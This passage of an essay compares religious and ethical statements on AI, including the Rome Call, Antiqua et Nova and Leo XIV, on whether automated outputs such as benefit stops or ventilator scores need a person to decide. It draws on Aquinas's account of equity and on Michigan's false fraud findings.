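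Leo's October speech to scientists requires at least effective human oversight of decisions that affect life. The experts' appeal of September 2025 goes further and rules out life-or-death decisions by AI in healthcare, but religious leaders didn't issue it.

In the table below, "forbids" means the text rules out the output unless a person settles the case. "Conditions" means the text sets requirements for the system or its users but doesn't require a person to settle each case. "Inferred" marks a verdict that goes beyond the text's wording.

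| Output | Evangelical statement | Rome Call | *Antiqua et Nova* | Leo XIV in 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Allows (inferred) | Conditions | Conditions (inferred) | Does not address | Conditions |
| Block on a payment | Does not address | Conditions | Conditions (inferred) | Conditions (inferred) | Conditions |
| Benefit stop, no appeal | Does not address | Conditions | Forbids (inferred) | Forbids (inferred) | Conditions |
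| Benefit stop, with appeal | Does not address | Conditions | Conditions (inferred) | Conditions (inferred) | Conditions |
| Ventilator score | Conditions | Conditions | Forbids (inferred) | Conditions | Conditions |

The table leaves out the other shared texts because they deal with weapons or with human control of AI in general, not with any of these outputs.

The Rome Call and the Pro-Human AI Declaration each have the same entry in every row. The Call asks for reliability, explanation and someone to take responsibility, and the Declaration asks that people choose whether to delegate and be able to override the result. The Call does ask for more when more is at stake, since it encourages new regulation especially for technologies with a higher risk of affecting human rights. But this regulation is meant to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, which would not by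 itself put a person in charge of assigning a ventilator. Only the Catholic columns contain the word "forbids". A Catholic could argue against any of those entries, but the argument would be weak in the ventilator case.

### Deciding once, by setting the rule

A defender of binding outputs can reply that people do decide all these cases, but they decide once, when they set the rule, and the machine only applies it. Bartlett made this argument about self-driving cars when he defended the evangelical statement.

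Aquinas gives the reply unexpected support. In the *Summa Theologiae* he follows Aristotle in holding that it is better to regulate things by law than to leave them to judges, for three reasons. It is easier to find a few wise people to write laws than many to judge cases. Lawmakers can take their time, while a judge must rule when the case comes up. And lawmakers don't know whom their laws will affect, so love, hatred and greed sway them less. All three reasons apply to New York's task force, which wrote its rules with no dying patient in front of it and might well have done better than a tired officer deciding at three in the morning.

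The reply also fits part of what the popes have said. Francis (2024), in *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting*, repeats that a machine makes its technical choice on the basis of "well-defined criteria or on statistical inferences". Somebody chose the well-defined criteria, such as New York's cut-off of 11. This is less true of statistical inferences. If a model learns from old files that people who often move house tend to cheat, no official adopted a rule against those people. The officials adopted a model and a goal, and they may not know what rule they are enforcing.

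Even people who choose a rule carefully won't foresee every case it applies to. Aquinas gives the example of the law that you must return what someone has left in your keeping. It is a good law, but he thinks it would be wrong to follow it when a madman asks for his sword back. He counts the readiness to set aside the letter of the law in such cases as a virtue, usually called equity. A programmer could add an exception for madmen, but it wouldn't cover Aquinas's second example, a sane man who wants his sword back to fight against his own country.

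Under Michigan's rule, a missing reply counted as a sign of fraud. Whoever wrote it seems not to have considered that people stop checking an unemployment account when they find a job. A clerk could probably have learned this in an afternoon by telephoning a few claimants.

Mercy is a separate difficulty because it can be called for even when whoever wrote the rule foresaw everything. Like the borrower who defaulted because of her son's funeral, a man who overclaimed $300 in the month his wife was dying may deserve an exception to a fair rule. Software could cancel every penalty in the month of a spouse's death, but that is another rule, and it would not help a man whose brother was dying. The Vatican departments warn that people may set aside the parts of life they can't quantify and then forget them. A benefits office where nobody could forgive a debt would be an example.

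A person can supply equity and mercy after the output takes effect, as long as whoever is harmed can wait for them. The customer whose payment the bank blocks needs only a few minutes of somebody's attention. The man who overclaimed can appeal against his penalty, though he may be short of money until he wins. A patient refused a ventilator will probably die before anyone hears his appeal, so if the laboratory mixed up his blood samples, someone has to notice before the output takes effect. The argument that people decide by setting the rule is therefore weakest for the ventilator and strongest for the brake, where nobody has time to step in and there is nothing to forgive.

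Still, when ventilators are scarce, an officer who shows mercy to one patient takes the machine from another, who may have no one to plead for him. Scoring by a fixed rule protects that second patient. So the best reason to have an officer at this point is to catch mistakes and unforeseen facts, and a hospital could sensibly let her correct a score but not ignore it.

### When a person only signs

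An output may still be binding in practice even with a person in the process. Michigan's staff were involved in nearly 10,000 false fraud findings. Their error rate was about half that of the software alone, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement doesn't necessarily explain the lower rate.

Leo calls for informed oversight, the Rome Declaration demands more time for decisions, and Lifeway requires ministers to verify what AI gives them. All three ask a person to do more than sign off on an AI's output. The evangelical signers of 2019 ask only for oversight or review in war, and the Rome Call doesn't mention a reviewer.

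A triage officer who copies a score of 12 onto a form and signs it has formally made the decision. The Vatican departments would also expect her to find out whether the score was right.
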